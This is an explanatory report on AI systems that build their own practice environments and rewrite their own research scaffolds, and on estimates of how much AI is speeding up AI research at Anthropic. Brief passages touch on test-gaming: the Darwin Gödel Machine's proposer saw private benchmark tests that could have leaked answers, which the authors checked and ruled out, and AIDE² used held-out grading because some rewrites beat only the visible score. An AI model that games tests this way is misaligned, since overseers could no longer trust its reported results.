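AI systems can already build some of their own training environments. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimisation problem as a formula, a program and a story. It then sees only the story and has to reconstruct the formula and program, which outside software checks. The model practised this way for 15 rounds.

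Gupta and Joshi report less reliable results from repairing faulty coding environments. When language models wrote new tests for them, 61.9% of the tests rejected a solution known to be correct. But an automated process that ran the repairs before accepting them fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60. AI can probably build many environments of this kind, because the tests can be checked against a known solution. Reed's examples are harder, since nobody has a correct answer for how to manage a research programme. A lack of data is therefore more likely to hold back research judgement and broad capabilities than to hold back code optimisation.

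### Practice in simulated physical worlds

A simulator lets a robot or car practise quickly and crash without harm, but what the machine learns is useful only if the simulator is realistic enough. Judging by self-driving cars, such practice carries over only in part. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving technology developed through a self-play process similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours. Safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn.

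Future simulators may be easier to build. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a language model could set a robot's goals, a neural network such as Google DeepMind's Genie could generate the surroundings, and a model that interprets images could judge success. Any of these models could be wrong, unlike the rules of chess. If the simulated floor has too much grip, for example, the robot may learn to walk in a way that makes it fall on a real floor. More practice in the simulator would not correct this, because the simulated floor would still have too much grip.

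Davidson thinks that an AI with a general method of learning might need only a small number of real examples to confirm that its skills carry over. Sceptics reply that current models do not understand messy physical settings well enough to simulate them, and won't until they have more data from those settings. The history of self-driving cars supports the sceptics, though it is weaker evidence about a system that learns much more efficiently than today's.

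AI research mostly avoids this problem because its experiments train real neural networks. AI systems could therefore get much better at improving algorithms while robots still need years of practice in the physical world.

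## Programs that rewrite their own research tools

Self-made practice changes a model's parameters, while the program that runs the practice stays as people wrote it. In other systems, the parameters stay fixed and an AI edits the code around the model, which in some cases includes the code that finds and makes improvements. This takes much less computation than training a new model, because each candidate is only a different version of a program.

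### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent, had it edit its own code, and tried each new version on programming tasks.

The agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and a Python scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It could change anything in the scaffold, including its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. The model, the test tasks and the rule for choosing which version to edit next stayed fixed. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems users reported in open-source software. Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on this benchmark rose from 20.0% to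 50.0%. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The system keeps every version that still works in an archive, and any of them can be the parent of the next. The chance of choosing a version is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gives weaker versions a chance to lead somewhere, and the ancestors of the final best agent did include two that scored worse than their own parents.

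### One change from proposal to adoption

The first agent's editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file, so the agent had to rewrite the entire file to correct one line.

After the agent failed a task, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, received the agent's code, a log of what the agent had tried, its unsuccessful fix and the test results. o1 had to find one general improvement that would help with any software project, and describe it as a request to a software engineer. In this case, o1 requested a more precise editing tool. The agent then made this change to its own code, and the new version could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text.

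The new version first attempted 10 tasks, to check that it could still edit code, and then 50 more. Versions that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two went on to another 140. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing the 41 or so versions that still worked accounts for about two-thirds of the run's total cost.

A version could enter the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Versions with higher scores were more likely to become parents themselves. The system also tried several versions of the finer editing tool, and their scores differed greatly. A person with the same idea might have tried one bad version and given up.

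The diagnosis could have passed on the answers, because o1's input included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes and found no solutions written into the agent's code.

### Whether the improver got better

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment but had the original agent make every edit instead of letting improved agents do so. This version scored 39.0%, compared with 50.0% for the full system. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it scored 28.0%, compared with 38.0%. About 51% of the full system's new versions could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did the editing.

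This is some of the best published evidence that a program can become better at improving itself, with two caveats. First, the full system and the control ran for the same number of rounds, but the control cost only about $10,000. The full system cost more partly because versions that work get longer tests, and the control's gains tapered off quickly, so more rounds might not have helped it much. Second, the SWE-bench result comes from a single run of the full system, and a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in those runs probably doesn't explain a ten-point advantage.

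The archive mattered about as much as the self-improvement. The system reached 39.7% when it always edited its best version so far, and only 23.0% when it always edited the latest working version. The system could change only part of its improver. The agent that carried out the edits improved, but o1 proposed the edits throughout, and people had written the archive's rules.

The gains carried over to other models unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% with the first scaffold to 59.5% with the evolved one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the scaffold that the system evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' Polyglot scores by little more than one point each. It seems to have fixed weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

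### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs people give it. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator to score new versions. Two Gemini models then propose edits, a fast one that produces many and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ones. The evaluator runs each new program, usually starting with easy tests, and the system stores the programs and their scores in a database to include in later prompts. AlphaEvolve doesn't change the models or the evaluator, but it can optionally evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which are a small part of the system.

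A search typically needs thousands of proposals, and testing one can take around 100 hours of computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a job that tested about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. The researchers first ran a small search, worked out why scores on held-out data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and then ran a larger search.

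AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This made the chip program for that operation 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Because this speedup cut training time by 1%, the program must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total, and making it infinitely fast would save only that 5%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%, each in a part of the process that still had room for improvement.

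AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it cut the time needed to optimise chip programs from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips. By then the system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

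Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with better language models. This creates a loop in which better models find better algorithms, which make training the next models more efficient. But each turn of the loop requires a full training run that people plan, and the 1% saving is too small to improve the next model much. AlphaEvolve probably has a larger effect by saving engineers' time.

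### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measurable goal, then edits and runs the program until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and proposes a rewrite of the research agent. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade than the best so far, the second agent edits that version in the next round.

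The grade comes from a fixed set of tasks covering machine learning, contest-style optimisation puzzles and the design of scaffolds for other agents. The research agent sees one score while it works, but its grade depends on held-out data it never sees. Using held-out data mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current best agent on the visible score. Every agent has the same budget for each task, so an agent cannot get a better grade by spending more. The models are also fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

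In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind the work, had developed a research agent over two years, and that agent scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues give budgets for individual tasks, such as $5 per attempt on some of the later tests. They don't give a total cost, but they describe the cost of more runs as prohibitive.

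The first agent, AIDE₀, always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the entire history of its attempts into each prompt. The last accepted agent, AIDE₈₅ (from step 85), switches between five strategies and periodically tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed budget.

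Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation puzzles) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine learning research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 |
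| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 |
| Weco's own agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 |

The gains carried over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection set. They also extended to other models, though again unevenly. On the optimisation puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash with the AIDE₈₅ scaffold scored 1,858, while Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 with the original scaffold scored 1,796 on the same budget. On the machine learning contests, AIDE₈₅ made no measurable difference to Fable 5's results.

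### Do later rounds go faster?

In the main AIDE² run, Weco's own agent did all the editing, and each accepted rewrite became the agent to be edited in the next round. By the definition used here, this was a fixed procedure improving something else, so the paper's title slightly overstates what the run did.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step in what they call the "ignition test". They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's agent in charge for another three. All six runs started by editing AIDE₄₇. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with Weco's agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent, but the runs varied too much for this difference to mean much. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right. It is still evidence against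 a large effect, since an agent twice as good at improving agents would probably have finished with a noticeably higher grade.

The main run shows no acceleration either. The loop accepted five rewrites in its first 50 steps and two in the rest. AIDE₄₇ slightly outperforms AIDE₈₅ on two of the four outside benchmarks, and most of the gain on the other two had come by step 47. Seven rewrites are too few to establish a trend, but progress should slow if the improver stays the same and finds the easy changes first.

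Noise in the tests may also slow such a loop. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test runs. As the remaining improvements shrink, the loop has to run more tests or accept changes that scored well only by chance, even if the quality of its proposals doesn't decline.

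The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is more encouraging, since self-improvement led to more progress in 80 rounds. But the comparison doesn't show that progress was faster in the later rounds than in the earlier ones.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also let the AI edit the procedure for modifying the agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be, because an agent that codes well may still produce weak descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, without waiting for a separate round of improvement.

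### Would plain search do as well?

A system that tests a hundred candidates and keeps the best will usually find something better than it started with, however it generates the candidates. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares several elaborate systems with two simple ones. One simple system asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other does this in several rounds and includes a random selection of earlier working programs in each new prompt.

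AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, the second simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. It did much worse than AlphaEvolve on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert hints, so this gap doesn't show that its search method is better. The researchers expect their findings to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study of theorem proving that found something similar at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

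How people set up a problem mattered more than the method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider range of functions, and every method they tested reached 0.3482. This reformulation by people improved the value about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

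Of the experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, the one with scaffolds is the closest to self-improvement. Each method designed dozens of scaffolds for answering mathematics competition questions and picked the one with the best score. The chosen scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on a new set of questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer dropped only about five points and did better overall. The searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck, because each test used only about 100 answers. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly, even independent sampling found one about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

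None of this tested the Darwin Gödel Machine or AIDE², and both guard against lucky winners to some extent, by testing promising agents more or by repeating each task. The AIDE² results also allow a rough check of whether more search could replace a better scaffold. On the optimisation puzzles, the rewrites raised the score by 254 points at $5 per attempt. Raising the budget to $20 and allowing more time added only another 68 points. The better scaffold therefore raised the score more than quadrupling the budget did, at least when the larger budget went to an agent that already had that scaffold. This comparison leaves out the cost of the eight-day run that found the scaffold. Whether 99 independent rewrites of AIDE₀ would have produced an equally good agent remains untested.

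### Retraining the model inside the loop

If the model is fixed, a better scaffold mostly just makes better use of what the model can already do. Suppose the model solves a task in 5% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes ten attempts and always recognises a correct one will solve it about 40% of the time. If the model never succeeds, ten attempts are no better than one, unless the scaffold can break the task into steps that the model can manage. The model therefore sets a limit that more rounds of editing will not remove, though that limit may be well above the starting point, as the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% shows.

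A fixed evaluator sets a second limit. Once an agent solves nearly all the test tasks, the scores no longer show which changes help, and someone has to write harder tests. Improvements in anything the tests don't measure also go unnoticed.

Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they left this to future work because training is expensive. Some systems do train a model during the search, on a smaller scale. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adjusts a model's parameters to the problem it is solving. ThetaEvolve trains a small model with rewards during the search, according to *DeltaEvolve* (2026). In both systems, the model that proposes changes learns from their results, so part of the improver changes too. But this makes the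 model better at one mathematical problem, which is far short of making it better at AI research.

ReSI, the safety system from Zheng and colleagues, retrains a whole model in each round. Across four models, it reduced the average success rate of a type of attack not seen in training from 86% to 31%. The lowest rate among the leading commercial models they tested was 57%. This shows that an automated loop can repeatedly run experiments, choose a training recipe and produce a better model. However, the retrained model was only the subject of the research, and becoming safer did not make it better at finding the next recipe.

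## How much AI is speeding up AI research

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved research tools on a small scale. If the same kind of feedback is at work in an AI company, its models should improve faster over time, because the staff use each model to develop the next. At Anthropic in 2026, each contributor added about eight times as much code as before, staff said in polls that AI made them about twelve times faster, and the models improved about twice as fast. These figures are compatible, because staff can write far more code and work much faster without the models improving at the same rate.

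### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The estimate that models are improving twice as fast comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

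The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. These assumptions affect the estimate because a capability index has no natural unit, and moving the hard tasks further apart on the scale makes recent gains look larger. Under the different assumptions, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

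The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

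Part of the rise may also come from a single jump. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, during this period, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. A jump with no later acceleration fits less well once the unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

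### Why the result covers only well-specified tasks

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Benchmarks consist of such tasks, so an index built from benchmarks cannot show much about other work. Even in programming, work that passes the tests may not be usable. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

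A gap of this kind would distort the estimate of acceleration only if the gap were widening. If half of the passing changes were unusable both before and after October 2025, the number of usable ones would still have grown at the same rate as the scores.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. These data cover different companies and use a different measure from METR's figure for Anthropic, so they don't refute that figure, but they are a good reason not to extend it to research as a whole.

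### Separating AI's contribution from that of compute

Training compute was growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate already reflects its steady growth. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures, confidently ruled this out.

The other possible causes are harder to separate. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, an 80% share means that AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one. The 80% is a subjective judgment. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and the company redacted METR's reasons.

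AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing most of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on training by reward. A new training method can therefore have an effect as large as the one METR found.

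Experimental compute is another possible cause, and ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule it out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

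software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles experimental compute to match. The labour gain multiplies progress by 1.46 (2^0.55) and the compute gain multiplies it by 1.37 (2^0.45), so together they double it. AI gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives about 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

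Tadepalli infers what Anthropic had reason to do, without measuring what it did. The argument also assumes that the price of compute doesn't depend on how much the company uses. If each doubling of compute made further compute much more expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it, and AI's share would be larger.

Whether this compute should count as part of AI's contribution depends on the question. Anthropic might never have added it without AI, so AI may have indirectly caused the whole 80%. But for self-sustaining acceleration, where compute is held fixed, only the part due to AI's labour counts, which is about 44% of the acceleration on Tadepalli's figures.

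### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

AI may need to make researchers about ten times faster for models to improve twice as fast, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra notes that researchers improve only algorithmic efficiency, while progress also depends on training compute. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues use, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from efficiency. If progress went twice as fast, effective compute would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) in a year. If training compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold, which would have taken almost 3.3 years at the old rate. Cotra estimates that efficiency has to grow 2.5 to 3 times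 as fast as before, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so that

growth in efficiency ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than it did before, tripling the growth in efficiency takes nine times as much labour, because √9 = 3. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9.

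Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Maintaining the new pace then takes more labour, and AI has to supply the extra because the human workforce is growing no faster than before. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain. In Cotra's picture, each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside and does everything faster, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues, which is different from having the help of ten people.

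The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the measured acceleration. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused all the acceleration and that efficiency accounted for half of earlier progress. In the last column, experimental compute instead grows in step with researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli suggests.

| Overall progress, compared with the earlier rate | Growth in efficiency | Researcher speed-up, experimental compute on its old path | Researcher speed-up, experimental compute rising in step |
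|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 | 4.8 |

So METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with researchers being barely faster or 23 times faster. At the main estimate of 1.9, the needed speed-up would fall from nearly eightfold to less than threefold if experimental compute kept pace. Cotra seems right that researchers have to speed up by more than the models do, but the "tenfold" figure depends heavily on an assumption about compute that the public evidence doesn't settle.

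Cotra points out that the figure fits reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The reports came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

### Eight times as much code

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the amount of code merged into the company's shared codebase per contributor. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to estimate how much this might speed up research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, the model gives a researcher speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times. This is much less than eightfold because extra code is worth less without more ideas to test and more analysis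 of the results.

Even 2.8 may be too high, because a line of code may be worth less than before. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the speed-up to about 2.1. People also have AI write things they would never have written by hand, such as a new web interface for watching long experiments or a complete second analysis to check one number. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

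By Cotra's first two steps, making researchers 2.8 times faster would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3, well short of METR's main estimate. The two estimates may still be compatible, because the code figures come from the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic had stronger models by October. Kwa also assumed that AI gave no help outside coding, which is probably too pessimistic.

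Staff surveys give higher estimates. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was that AI had raised people's output fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour. Greenblatt thought such a large speed-up very unlikely. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

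When asked how much more valuable their work has become, people may instead report how much faster they finish tasks. For this reason, a survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. If AI does a 20-hour task in one hour, it is 20 times faster, but the gain in value is small if nobody would have thought the task worth doing without AI.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows that OpenAI's researchers began using coding agents far more, and presumably that they found them worth the compute. But the figure has a similar limitation, because it measures how much compute the company used for AI coding, and the resulting research could have grown by much less.

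### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-reports. In the early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. AI slowed the developers down by about 20% on average, though they believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerns much weaker models and developers with little experience of using them. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seemed to speed developers up, but its follow-up trial had become unreliable. Developers knew they might have to work without AI on any task they submitted, so they held back the tasks on which AI helped most, which made AI look less useful than it is. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The older trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them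 faster or slower, which is a reason to discount the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's Slack polls.

A newer design compares two AI models, so no participants have to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those randomly assigned to Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with at least one AI research task. But the pilot did not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task was also unusually convenient, because a script's running time gives a clear score.

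### Coding, experiments and the choice of problems

Suppose a research project takes ten days: four writing code, four waiting for training runs, and two deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

Better experiments reduce the waiting time. A researcher might answer the same question with a smaller model, stop a hopeless run early, or find a bug before starting the run it would have ruined. If this halves the waiting time as well, the project takes 4.4 days and the speed-up is about 2.3.

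Choosing better problems can lead to more discoveries even if each project takes just as long. If one project in twenty used to produce a useful improvement and now one in ten does, the researcher makes twice as many discoveries in the same time. This doubling multiplies the gain from faster coding and better experiments, so discoveries would come about 4.5 times as often.

Fast coding can partly make up for poor choices of experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. This works only while there is enough compute to run the experiments. If a team tests ten times as many ideas and the extra ones are worse, it needs nearly ten times the compute but makes fewer than ten times the discoveries.

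So far, AI seems to have helped most with coding. In April 2026, Anthropic said of its Mythos Preview model that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". By October, staff were describing early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 found a similar difference between coding and judgment in publicly available models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. On tasks that software can check, progress continued along an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers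 considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend on checkable tasks is probably more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long each task takes a person. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

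### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio described, provides the clearest evidence against a fully automated researcher. Agents were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the conference but not yet made public, so they could not look up the answers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

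Each agent ran on Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 for the model, extra credits for running experiments, and access to the open web. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
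| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, decided the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both cases, they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

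Grader bias probably doesn't explain the result, although the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures.

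Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. An earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers to a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated.

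Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers, which is a small sample, and they plan to test newer models on more. Their result is still compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, where people choose most of the questions and can abandon a bad approach after a day. An agent that fails as an independent researcher can save these people a lot of time. The failures matter more for how far the speed-up can go, because as AI makes coding faster, a larger share of each project depends on judgment and compute.

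## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

If a company's models start improving twice as fast as before, the improvement may be self-reinforcing, or the company may have received a one-off boost. The company could tell which by no longer adding chips and staff. Progress would then keep speeding up only if better AI raised research effort fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

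### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition on three numbers. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort (R). In a simple version of their model, and in suitable units, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at the rate

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort doubles and then stays level, progress speeds up at first and slows again as the easier ideas run out. By the time the growth rate is back where it started, efficiency has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is the returns to research.

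When AI does some of the research, effort does not stay level, because higher efficiency gives more capable models and more capable models add effort. If effort rises in proportion to A^k, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λk − β). It therefore increases with A if λk is greater than β, or in other words if (λ/β) × k is greater than 1. The exponent k is the product of two responses, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

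returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

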